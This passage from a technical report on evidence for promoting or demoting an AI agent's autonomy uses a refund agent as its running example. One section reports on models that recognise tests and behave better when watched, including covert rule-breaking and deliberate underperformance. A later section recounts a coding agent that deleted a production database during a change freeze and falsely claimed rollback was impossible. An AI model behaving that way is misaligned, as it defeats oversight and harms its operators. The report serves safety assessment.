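The retailer can check for the first two changes without waiting for graded outcomes by using the same labels each week and comparing the mix with the one in the promotion record. If hard refunds rise from 10 to 20 percent, the observed failure rates for each group predict an overall failure rate of about 0.9 percent, well above break-even.

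### Agents that behave differently when observed

The calculations so far do not account for an agent that behaves differently because its actions are reviewed. The retailer's agent may be told in its instructions that a staff member will check each refund. If those instructions change on promotion, the agent gets a different input and may act differently, without any intent to deceive. For instance, it might propose a doubtful refund because someone will check it, then keep paying doubtful refunds when nobody does.

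A more serious possibility is that a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The rate of such actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Apollo and OpenAI therefore couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The percentages come from an old model in artificial situations, so they don't show how a current refund agent behaves.

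Even careful researchers find it difficult to keep agents from recognising a test. Princeton researchers auditing their own software found that file paths given to the agents contained the name of the GAIA benchmark, which effectively revealed that they were being evaluated. The team removed the name but did not report whether its presence had changed the agents' behaviour.

Kaur explains why this kind of awareness undermines a clean record. A result favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time is about a twentieth as likely to produce 598 clean runs as one that fails 0.5 percent of the time, so a clean record counts strongly against the weaker agent. But if the weaker agent fails only 0.5 percent of the time while someone is reviewing it, both agents are equally likely to produce the record, and it is no evidence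 about which one the retailer has.

A larger test doesn't solve the problem. Kaur considers a model that infers it is being tested and then follows one policy throughout. However many runs there are, they provide no more evidence about the model's safety than that single choice of policy, just as 1,000 runs from one template with a correlation of 1 provide no more evidence than one run.

Conditions before and after promotion should look as similar to the agent as possible. If the harness handles approval and the agent's instructions never mention it, removing the approval step changes less of what the agent sees. An agent that issues refunds might still infer whether they need approval from how long they take to go through.

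### When someone chooses which runs fail

Random sampling works because failures are as likely to be sampled as successes. If 1 percent of refunds go wrong at random, about 1 percent of the refunds in any large random sample will have gone wrong. Confidence bounds quantify how far the sample's failure rate is likely to be from the true rate, and they depend entirely on this equal chance of selection.

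The inference from logged runs to later ones fails if an agent or an attacker can choose when failures happen. A fraudster has little reason to test a system while staff check every payment, and much more reason once they stop. The earlier record may therefore contain no fraud, and a longer record would not fix this. The same applies to an agent that behaves well until its authority increases. In both cases the promotion decision itself affects whether failures occur, and runs logged before the decision cannot include that effect.

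The cap on changes in the mix of requests fails for the same reason. An attacker who discovers one request that the agent always gets wrong can send it as often as the retailer's systems accept it, so that request could become more than a few times as common, which is the most the cap allows. The cap may still be sensible for ordinary requests, such as those about broken kettles. Rabanser and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of their study, so its robustness scores cover only accidents and ordinary variation.

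Random checks after promotion restore some of the guarantee. If the retailer picks refunds for review at random after the agent has acted, and neither the agent nor the customer can predict the choice, neither can steer failures away from the sample. The retailer can then put a valid bound on the failure rate for the period it sampled. The bound covers only refunds already paid and may not hold for later ones, for example if an attacker starts the next day.

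## Rare and severe failures

A log of 1,000 runs contains very little information about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, even if next month's refunds resemble last month's and nobody chooses when failures happen. The success rate also doesn't reflect how severe such a failure is.

### Weighting failures by cost

Suppose the refund agent makes an ordinary mistake, such as paying slightly too much, in 0.5 percent of runs, at an average cost of $20. Once in 10,000 runs it also corrupts the payments database, which costs the retailer $1 million. The severity-weighted loss multiplies the probability of each kind of failure by its cost:

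ordinary mistakes: 0.005 × $20 = $0.10 per run

database failures: 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $100 per run

Database failures account for 99.9 percent of the expected loss, but about 90 percent of 1,000-run logs contain none. The average loss in logs without one is about 10 cents per run. If a log does contain a database failure, its average is at least $1,000 per run, so no log of this length can have an average close to the true $100.10.

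One corrupted database lowers the success rate from 99.5 to 99.4 percent, the same drop that one more $20 mistake would cause. An agent that makes a $20 mistake in 2 percent of runs but cannot damage the database would miss the retailer's threshold, even though its mistakes cost an average of only 40 cents per run.

Severity classes give each kind of failure its own limit. The table assumes that the retailer will accept an expected loss of 10 cents per run from each class, and that the log contains no failures in that class. The run counts come from the zero-failure formula at 95 percent confidence.

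| Class | Cost of one failure | Highest acceptable rate | Clean runs needed | Time at 100 runs a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small overpayment | $20 | 1 in 200 | 598 | 6 weeks |
| Large payment to a fraudster | $2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | About 60,000 | 12 years |
| Corrupted database | $1 million | 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 5,800 years |

A limit of 1 database failure in 100,000 runs would still allow an expected loss of $10 per run, and the retailer would need about 300,000 clean runs, or 58 years, to show that the agent meets it. The retailer has so far logged 1,000 runs without a database failure, which shows only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. At 0.3 percent, the expected loss would be $3,000 per run.

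### The classic arguments about testing

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so seeing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

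Testing would still take too long even if testers fixed bugs as they found them. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the falling failure rate of a real program as testers fixed its bugs, and extended the trend to the required rate. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that reliability improves more slowly as debugging continues because frequent bugs show up first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. The paper cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution.

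They also work out what a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the system. After a period *t₀* without a failure, the chance of surviving a further period *t* is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

This is one half when *t* = *t₀*. After 1,000 runs without a database failure, an observer who knew nothing else about the refund agent should give even odds to another 1,000 without one. The chance of a year of 5,200 refunds without a failure would be 16 percent. These estimates are too pessimistic for most refund agents, because the retailer knows other things, such as which databases the agent can write to, though that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the 1,000 runs.

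The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Showing with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars match this rate takes 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving nonstop. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 percent takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

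In Kalra and Paddock's analysis, a few million miles of test driving could demonstrate an acceptable injury rate, because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Similarly, the retailer's log is good evidence about small overpayments but almost none about rare and severe failures involving the database.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their one-in-a-billion target takes only 16 days. They call such figures optimistic, since slow systems usually need more time per input and something must also check every answer. A refund agent fits the exception fairly well. Runs in the *AgentAssay* experiments cost about 3 cents on average, and at that rate 300,000 simulated refunds would cost around $9,000.

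In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but that confidence then depends on whether the test harness and the "oracle" (their word for what this report calls a grader) are trustworthy. For example, a simulated payments database may lack the defect that lets the agent corrupt the real one. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that others have attributed to them. How much anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available.

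### Conservative Bayesian inference

One reply to Kalra and Paddock relies on that other evidence. Developers test and verify a car before it reaches the road, so they already know something about its safety. But using that knowledge in a Bayesian calculation normally requires a complete prior distribution, and when failures are rare or absent, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

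Conservative Bayesian inference, as used in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as "we are 90 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than our engineering goal". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result.

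Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and *p* the less demanding failure rate that the assessor wants to claim. For a clean record, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*, where a failing system is hardest to tell from a passing one. After *n* clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is at most *p* is then at least

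θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The engineering goal for the cars was a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim was that they are as safe as human drivers. With 90 percent prior confidence in the goal, the cars need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. With 10 percent confidence, they need 476 million. The next table applies the formula to the refund agent, with an engineering goal of one database failure in a million runs.

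| Prior confidence in the goal of 1 in a million | Clean runs for 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 571,000 |
| 50% | About 327,000 |
| 90% | About 83,000 |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows that the confidence comes mostly from what the retailer knew before the runs. A retailer that is already 95 percent sure needs no runs, and for one that is 90 percent sure, 1,000 clean runs raise its confidence only to 90.08 percent. The retailer therefore needs good grounds for the initial 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these could come from a simple safety subsystem, separate from the machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional means. The retailer's equivalent would be its database permissions, which are ordinary software, and not the agent's record of politeness with customers.

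Under the conservative method, no amount of testing without failures can support a claim stronger than the engineering goal. Failures also greatly increase the amount of testing required. In one example with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires about 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion for the classical method.

A prior that is cautious for one quantity may not be cautious for another, as Zhao and colleagues warn. Suppose the retailer has 90 percent prior confidence and 1,000 clean runs. If it reuses the prior from the table, its expected loss from database failures is about $1.90 per run. The least favourable prior for expected loss puts the remaining 10 percent near a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which 1,000 clean runs can't rule out. The expected loss is then about $40 per run, far more than the $2 the retailer saves by dropping a review.

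An update to the agent weakens the evidence again. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80 percent confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The assessor's strong confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the old version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain well enough how the models work.

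The more recent *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies the method to gradual deployment through "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage depends on a conservative estimate of the chance of getting through a limited future period without a failure. A retailer could use this to let the agent issue 500 unreviewed refunds, then 1,000, and so on. This limits early exposure, but the first stage still relies on prior confidence.

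### Controls that work without a long record

If the retailer can't show that a severe failure is rare enough, it can try to make the failure impossible, less damaging or easier to notice in advance. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt an established engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers list the ways a system can fail, along with the causes, warning signs and controls for each, though they can't list a failure that nobody thought of. For the refund agent, the list would show that corrupting the database requires write access to tables that refunds don't use, so the obvious control is to remove that access. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account.

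Evaluators can count near misses, which are runs in which only a further barrier prevented the harm. For example, the agent tries to overwrite a payments table and the database blocks the write. Suppose the retailer finds three such attempts in 10,000 runs, and the permission check wrongly allows one forbidden write in 1,000. If the two faults are independent, the agent will overwrite the table about once in 3.3 million runs.

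Barriers may not fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report that separately written versions of a program fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, an unusual request that confuses the agent may also be one that the permission rules don't cover. Relying on trends in near misses is also risky. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the falling number of times that human drivers take over from self-driving cars. Like a falling correction rate, a decline in near misses may only mean that people are letting more problems pass. Near misses are most useful for finding weak barriers.

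Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see whether the system recovers. Jarmak proposes interrupting an agent at five points between work that hasn't started and work that is safely finished. For refunds, the most revealing point is after the payment system has paid but before the log records the payment. A replacement agent should recognise the earlier payment and not send another. Because every test contains the fault, its rarity in normal use doesn't matter, and 299 clean recoveries are enough to show that recovery works at least 99 percent of the time. This result covers only the faults the engineers injected. Littlewood and Strigini similarly regard stress testing of software as mainly a debugging aid, since software has no equivalent of the load at which a beam bends before it breaks.

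A spending cap limits the loss even if the retailer can't estimate the failure rate. If the harness refuses refunds above $200 and stops the agent once it has paid out $2,000 in a day, the agent can't exceed that daily total, however badly it misbehaves. The retailer has to trust the cap, but a cap is a few lines of ordinary code that engineers can test thoroughly. The cap doesn't protect the database, and it blocks some legitimate refunds. In the *Insuring Every Action* simulation, a fixed cap barely reduced the mean loss.

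### Reversible actions and the Replit deletion

Making an action reversible reduces the cost of a failure but not its frequency. If a tested backup cut the cost of a corrupted database from $1 million to $5,000, the expected loss would fall from $100 to 50 cents per run. But the retailer has to notice the corruption before the good backups expire, and a backup can't recover money that has left the retailer's account.

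A coding agent's deletion of a live database shows why operators need this protection. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, reported that an agent from Replit had deleted his production database during a freeze on changes. By his account, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development and production databases.

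Lemkin instructed the agent to freeze changes, but it could still make them. Jarmak points out that a warning in the prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities, and advises keeping the means of recovery outside the "failure domain", the set of things that one failure can destroy. For example, a backup gives little protection if the agent can delete it along with the database.

The incident proves that such a deletion can happen but provides almost no evidence of how often. Pan and colleagues use reports like this only to classify causes. They do not calculate rates from them because the reports rarely include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

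### The approval floor

Some actions should stay under review whatever the agent's record. Jarmak places a permanent approval floor beneath all action classes, and AWS's promotion rules also include a safety floor. For the refund agent, the floor might cover deleting customer records, changing the database structure and paying any refund above $1,000. It is sensible to include an action if its worst outcome would be so harmful that the retailer could not realistically collect enough logs to show that the outcome is rare enough.

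An approval floor ensures that somebody is asked, but that person may still approve a harmful action. If the retailer's reviewers caught dangerous database commands only 17 percent of the time, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, the expected loss would fall from $100 to $83 per run. A short floor probably helps, because reviewers who see one request a week have more reason to read it than those who see 50 an hour. Removing a permission is better than requiring approval if the agent never needs it.

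The gate also has to prevent rejected actions. Jarmak distinguishes such a gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection but leave the agent able to carry out the action. The retailer can test the gate by rejecting a harmless test command and confirming that nothing changed in the database.

### What a failed attempt erases

A severe failure may need several things to go wrong in turn, and the agent may get many chances. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse the clean record from Phuong and colleagues' tests of two early Gemini models on a dangerous four-step task. Each model's 40 failed tests support a 1 percent limit for 169 attempts if failures erase the agent's progress, but for only 10 attempts if they don't.

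The gap arises because an agent that loses its progress with every failure needs four successes in a row, while an agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability *p*, the chance of finishing within *B* attempts is roughly *Bp*⁴ in the first case. In the second, it is roughly (*Bp*)⁴/24 while *Bp* is small, so it grows with the fourth power of the number of attempts.

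An agent that passes each step 8.8 percent of the time would fail 40 times in a row about 2.5 percent of the time, so 40 straight failures don't quite rule out that pass rate at 97.5 percent confidence. With 169 attempts, such an agent completes the task less than 1 percent of the time if failures erase its progress, and more than 99.9 percent of the time if they don't.

The amount of testing needed varies just as widely. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed tests if every failure resets the task, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. Tasks that save progress only at some steps fall in between.

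An operator can influence which case applies. A refund agent that keeps its notes, login sessions and half-finished changes between runs may accumulate the conditions for a database failure over several weeks. If the harness starts each run in a fresh session and rolls back unfinished changes, less carries over from a failed attempt to the next one, so the same clean record supports a stronger claim.

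These limits assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in real use than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this assumption, and a shared cause can break it even if the average success rates are right. For example, if an administrator's password leaks into the agent's notes, every barrier that accepts the password may fail on the same day. Multiplying the small probabilities measured for each barrier separately would then greatly understate the risk.

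## How published promotion and demotion rules work

A cloud vendor, a security association and several researchers have published rules for giving an agent more authority as its record grows. The rules differ on what to measure and who should make the final decision. None bases its thresholds on data about how much harm agents cause after promotion.

### A weighted score over 50 actions

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes four tiers. A new agent starts at T1, where it can only read and list data. At T2 it can also write, with a person approving high-risk actions. At T3 it acts alone while the system flags anomalies for review, and at T4 it has full access and people audit its work afterwards.

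A score from 0 to 100 decides the tier. The score is a weighted average of five measures over the last 50 actions:

score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

Consistency falls when the agent's pattern of tool use drifts, and efficiency falls when the agent retries needlessly. Compliance covers guardrails and reasoning before acting. T2 starts at 41 points, T3 at 71 and T4 at 91. To enter a tier, an agent must stay at least 5 points above the tier's starting score for the entire window. The system then removes the policy that blocked the higher tier's tools. AWS describes no human sign-off for this step.

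Safety also has its own minimum score, so strong results elsewhere can't make up for a dangerous one, but accuracy has no minimum. Suppose the accuracy measure is the percentage of tasks done correctly, and the refund agent scores 100 on everything else. The retailer requires 99.5 percent accuracy, but the agent can enter T4 with 84 percent, because 0.25 × 84 + 75 = 96. It won't fall to the demotion line of 91 until its accuracy drops to 64 percent.

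The 50-action window is also very short. An agent that errs once in 100 actions gets through 50 actions without an error about 60 percent of the time. If each tool call counts as an action, the window covers at most about 16 refunds like the kettle one, which needs at least three calls.

If operators reject 30 percent of an agent's proposals, its safety score can't exceed 70. But safety makes up only a fifth of the total score, so an agent with one in five proposals rejected could still reach 96 points and enter T4, unless the safety floor is above 80. AWS doesn't say what the floor is. It offers the weights and tier boundaries as a starting template and presents no data to support them. An operator who uses the template should at least add a floor for accuracy and keep a separate score for each action class.

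### Correction rates and a person's authorisation

The Digital Apprentice, the scheme of Weber and Taneja, gives an agent a separate tier for each skill. The agent first observes people at work, then writes drafts in a sandbox, then produces drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally works alone under monitoring. Moving from the sandbox upwards depends on the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs that a person had to correct in a window of *N* consecutive outputs. For the current window *t*, promotion requires:

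- ρ(*t*) < ρ(*t* − 3), meaning a lower correction rate than three windows earlier.
- ρ(*t*) ≤ τ, where τ is the highest acceptable correction rate.
- A minimum share of outputs above a quality threshold, if the operator has a validated way to score quality.
- A recorded authorisation from a person.

Weber and Taneja set no values for *N*, τ or the quality threshold, so two operators could follow the scheme but apply very different standards.

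The first condition can delay promotion for the best agents. A correction rate can't fall below zero, so an agent that needed no corrections three windows ago fails the condition however well it performs now. With windows of 100 outputs, an agent whose underlying correction rate is steady at 5 percent meets the condition by chance 43 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for an agent steady at 1 percent and 27 percent for one at 0.5 percent. The second condition should stop most of the weaker agents, but the first still makes the stronger ones wait longer. Requiring a rate below τ in several consecutive windows would make more sense.

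Sato's Internet-Draft (a working document for internet standards) also has people decide whether to raise or lower an agent's authority, using recommendations that the proposed system generates from the agent's signed event history. Weber and Taneja require a person only for promotion. Their system automatically demotes a skill when the correction rate passes a limit or when requests differ too much from earlier ones, and the agent must then meet every condition again.

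### One ladder for each action class

Under Jarmak's proposal, a team picks one action class, defines a correct outcome for it, and decides how large a rise in failures would make wider authority unacceptable. The team then works out how many runs it needs to detect a rise of that size, because Jarmak proposes no universal number. If the results support promotion, the agent moves up one level of authority in that class only.

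The team must also test whether reviewers, before they see the answer, can predict what an action will affect, find the way to undo it and locate the evidence for the agent's claim. Jarmak bases this on a controlled study by Chen and colleagues, in which people who understood little of an agent's behaviour remained reluctant to automate more even as the agent became more capable. A refund reviewer who can't find earlier refunds on the same order would fail the test, and the retailer would learn that her approvals are weak evidence that the agent's refunds are correct.

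Jarmak found that the cutoff of 95 percent unmodified approvals was not based on any measurement. The cutoff also means little without a sample size. The exact lower bound on the long-run rate is 78 percent after 19 unmodified approvals out of 20, and 90 percent after 95 out of 100.

Khan and K S also use 95 percent in the autonomy levels they propose for coding agents. At least that share of the agents' claims to have finished something should have an independent check behind them before the agents may build on each other's work without approval at each step. The measured share in one developer's sessions was 42 percent. Khan and K S label the target a proposal, and their prototype can't yet enforce it properly. It detects that a check ran but not whether the check passed, so an agent could reach 95 percent even if all its tests failed.

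### Minimum weeks and sign-offs

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) names its levels after jobs. An Intern reads and reports, a Junior recommends actions that people approve, a Senior acts and notifies people afterwards, and a Principal works alone within its domain.

| Promotion to | Minimum time at the level below | Accuracy | Availability | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
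| Junior | 2 weeks | No requirement | Over 99% | Technical owner, business owner |
| Senior | 4 weeks | Over 95% | Over 99.5% | The same two and the security team |
| Principal | 8 weeks | Over 99% | Over 99.9% | The same three and the risk committee |

Each promotion also requires a security review, defined measures of business value and a record without critical incidents. This scheme is the most thorough about approvals, but it measures experience in weeks and sets no minimum number of actions. An agent that makes 20 recommendations in four weeks needs all 20 accepted, because 19 would be exactly 95 percent and the rule requires more. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time would achieve this about one time in eight. The incident rule is also poor at catching rare failures. An agent that corrupts the database once in 10,000 runs would probably get through eight weeks of refunds without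 doing so.

The framework also calls the 95 percent figure "accuracy" in one place and an acceptance rate in another, although the two can differ widely.

The Cloud Security Alliance lists refunds within set limits as suitable work for a Senior agent, which needs only 95 percent to qualify. If a review costs the retailer $2 and an uncaught failure costs $400, an agent with a true success probability of 95 percent would lose the retailer $14 per unreviewed refund, or about $73,000 a year. A 95 percent threshold would be right if an uncaught failure cost $50.

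Under the framework, any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* says that every level has explicit demotion gates but gives no figures for them. The alliance's June 2026 paper *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, which builds the framework into its wider governance model, is labeled "open peer review", so the rules may still change.

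### Autonomy certificates

In all of these schemes, the organisation that benefits from promotion also judges the evidence. Under a proposal for autonomy certificates, an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would judge it instead. A certificate would state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment.

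The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The outside body would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised submission.

In one proposed test, an agent attempts a set of tasks without human help and must reach a required success rate. If it doesn't, a person helps a little more in each round, first by approving actions and later by giving advice, until the agent succeeds. The help it needed determines its level. This could take five full rounds of testing, and the proposal doesn't specify the required success rate. The test also measures how much help an agent needs, not how much damage it does when it fails, so a refund agent could pass without help and still be unsafe to use unsupervised on the payments database.

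A certificate lapses when the agent or its environment changes, and the developer must renew it. A rise in failures would not by itself end a certificate, so the operator would still need its own demotion rule.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Evidence required | Who authorises promotion | What triggers demotion | Support for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Weighted score over 50 actions, with a safety floor | No human sign-off described | Score at the tier's lower limit, safety below its floor, or a detected prompt injection | A starting template without data |
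| Weber and Taneja | Low and falling correction rate for one skill | A named person's recorded decision | Correction rate or uncertainty above a limit | No values given |
| Jarmak | Enough runs in one action class to detect a stated rise in failures, and a test of reviewers | The operator's team | Left to the team | The team's own analysis |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Minimum weeks, accuracy, security tests, business value, no critical incidents | Two to four owners and committees | A significant incident, for Principals | None given |
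| Khan and K S | Independent checks behind the agent's claims | A scorecard that meets the gate | Any measure past its threshold | A measured baseline and a proposed target |
| Autonomy certificate | An autonomy case and private tests | An outside body | Changes to the agent or its environment | Threshold left open |

The retailer could combine the separate records and sample-size calculation from Jarmak, the named approvers from the Cloud Security Alliance and the automatic demotion from AWS, then set the thresholds based on its own costs.

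### Demotion and the margin

Most of these schemes demote agents more quickly than they promote them, and the retailer's costs support that. Putting an agent with a 99.9 percent success rate back under review for a week wastes about $170, while leaving an agent unreviewed for a week after its success rate has dropped to 90 percent costs about $3,000.

Demotion triggers that cover a short period work well only if the agent completes enough runs in that period. tianpan.co suggests automatic demotion if the error rate exceeds 5 percent over one hour, if the rate of human overrides doubles within four hours, or if a transaction exceeds a fixed ceiling. The retailer handles fewer than 20 refunds an hour, so a single detected failure would always exceed 5 percent, and an agent that just meets the 99.5 percent bar would lose its authority up to 26 times a year. At thousands of runs an hour, an agent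 with a 4 percent error rate, eight times what the retailer allows, would never set off the error-rate trigger. tianpan.co covers slow declines with a second set of triggers that send the case to a person within 24 hours.

A scheme can keep an agent near the bar from repeatedly gaining and losing authority by setting a lower standard for keeping authority than for earning it. Engineers call this margin hysteresis. The table shows the chance that a 1,000-run window leads to demotion under three limits.

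| True success probability | Demote above 5 failures | Demote above 10 failures | Demote above 15 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 38% | 1.3% | Under 0.1% |
| 99.0% | 93% | 42% | 5% |
| 98.0% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 85% |

A limit of 10 failures looks reasonable for the retailer. With it, the retailer will rarely demote an agent that meets the bar and will nearly always catch one that fails four times as often as allowed. It will catch an agent that succeeds 99.0 percent of the time less than half the time, because the limit leaves a margin above the failure rate the bar allows. As long as someone is still grading the runs, a sudden collapse will show up long before new runs have replaced all the old ones in the window. For example, if the window already holds five failures and the agent starts to fail one run in ten, it will pass the limit after about 60 more runs.

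AWS's 5-point margin is wide by comparison. One extra failed task in 50 lowers accuracy by 2 points and the total score by half a point, so an agent that just entered T4 can fail ten more tasks in 50 before it reaches the demotion line.

Weber and Taneja distinguish three possible causes of a rising correction rate: the agent has got worse, the experts have changed how they work, or the standard for judging outputs has changed. Suppose the retailer decides to replace cracked kettles instead of refunding them. Staff will correct every proposal to refund one until somebody updates the agent's instructions. Demotion is still right in the meantime, because the proposals are wrong under the new policy, but reverting to an older version of the agent would not fix them.

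Demotion has to change what the agent can do. In the AWS design, a gateway outside the agent checks every tool call against the current tier and hides tools that the tier forbids. Demotion restores the blocking policy, and if safety has fallen below the required minimum, the system also reinstalls the last version that passed its tests. Without such a barrier, actions can bypass the person who is supposed to approve them. Jarmak reports this risk from an audit of their own approval queue, which found scripts that kept running when a required component was missing. Having the agent attempt a harmless test refund after a demotion would reveal such a gap.

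### Raising the refund limit in stages

An operator can also expand an agent's authority by raising the value of the transactions it may handle alone. In an example from tianpan.co, an agent first issues refunds under $50 by itself, then under $100, and later under $200, with each increase based on its record at the previous limit. The blog states that such limits come from failure rates measured under supervision, but reports no measurements.

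The cost calculation supports promotion in stages, because a smaller possible loss justifies a lower standard for promotion. Suppose a wrong refund costs the retailer at most its own value, a review costs $2 and reviewers catch 80 percent of errors. The table is also based on 60, 25 and 10 refunds a week in the three bands, plus five above $200.

| Refund value | Break-even success probability | Clean runs to demonstrate it | Time needed |
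|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 95.0% | 59 | 1 week |
| $50 to $100 | 97.5% | 119 | 5 weeks |
| $100 to $200 | 98.75% | 239 | 24 weeks |

The retailer could end 60 percent of its reviews after one good week. It can collect evidence on more than one refund band at a time, because the agent keeps proposing larger refunds while staff review them. Each band needs its own record, since a $150 claim may involve more disputes than a $30 one.

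The table leaves out losses that don't shrink with the refund, such as losing a customer. It also treats each refund separately, but a fraudster who learns that refunds under $50 go unchecked can split a $200 claim into five smaller ones. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore asks for limits on cumulative impact as well as on single transactions. For refunds, that could mean a weekly total for each customer and each payment card.

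### Which changes should restart the count

*agent-risk* reports a small test of how well an old log applies to a new model. Given the same inputs and random seeds, the original model reproduced every logged run, while a new model reproduced none of 99. The new model may have done the tasks equally well in other ways, but the old outcomes could no longer be used in place of its own.

The published rules differ in how they handle changes to an agent. In the AWS design, each change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions starts a round of tests in a staging environment, and one unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. These tests are a sensible check for serious new faults, but a few dozen test cases can't show a 99.5 percent success rate. Every new agent starts at T1, but AWS doesn't specify whether a new version of an existing agent counts as new. The proposal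 for autonomy certificates requires renewal after any change to the agent or its environment, with a faster procedure for small changes.

A workable set of rules for the retailer might be:

| Change | What happens to the record |
|---|---|
| New model, including a provider's update behind the same name | Restart every action class |
| Edited refund instructions | Restart refunds, and run regression tests on the rest |
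| New tool or wider permission | Restart every class in which the agent could use it |
| New retry or memory behaviour in the harness | Restart the classes it affects |
| Corrected grader | Grade the old runs again |
| New product line | Keep the record, and report the new products separately |

A restart should also suspend any authority the agent was given because of its old record. Otherwise, a team whose agent has nine failures and a limit of ten could edit a sentence in the prompt, clear the failures and keep the agent running unsupervised.

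If every prompt edit restarts the count, a team that edits its prompt every month will never finish one, because 598 clean runs take six weeks at 100 refunds a week. The team can group its edits into a few releases a year, or keep the promoted version in service while staff review a new version on a share of the requests.

Agents that learn from corrections are harder to handle because they can change during a window without a new release. Weber and Taneja store each correction in a memory that affects later outputs within hours. The retailer could freeze the memory during the final count and treat later additions as a release.

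### Estimating the effect of a change from old logs

Restarting from zero may waste information, and *agent-risk* works out how much an old log can still establish. The method replays each logged run up to the first step at which the new rule would have acted differently. There are three possibilities:

- The two rules never differ, so the logged outcome stands.
- The new rule stops the run. The operator counts whatever harm and cost came before the stop, and uses a value declared in advance for the stop itself.
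- The agent would have continued along a path that the log doesn't contain. The operator must rerun the agent from a saved state or accept a range of possible outcomes.

For example, a monitor scores the risk of a run's four steps as 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a new gate would stop a run at any step that scores above 0.94. The gate would have stopped this run at the third step. If the log records only that the run caused harm, and not when, nobody can tell whether the stop would have prevented it. In one experiment, the log supported an upper limit on the harm rate of 6.4 percent with the timing of harm and 15.9 percent without it.

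The main experiment used 7,200 logged runs of an agent in a command-line sandbox that blocked no commands. The researchers wanted to use these runs to predict the effect of two gates that refuse risky commands and let the agent try something else. They had decided in advance to approve a gate only if the data showed, with 95 percent confidence, that its harm rate was at most 25 percent and its task success rate was at least 37 percent.

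| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rates compatible with the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate after rerunning the open cases | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision after reruns, and in live tests | Refuse | Approve |

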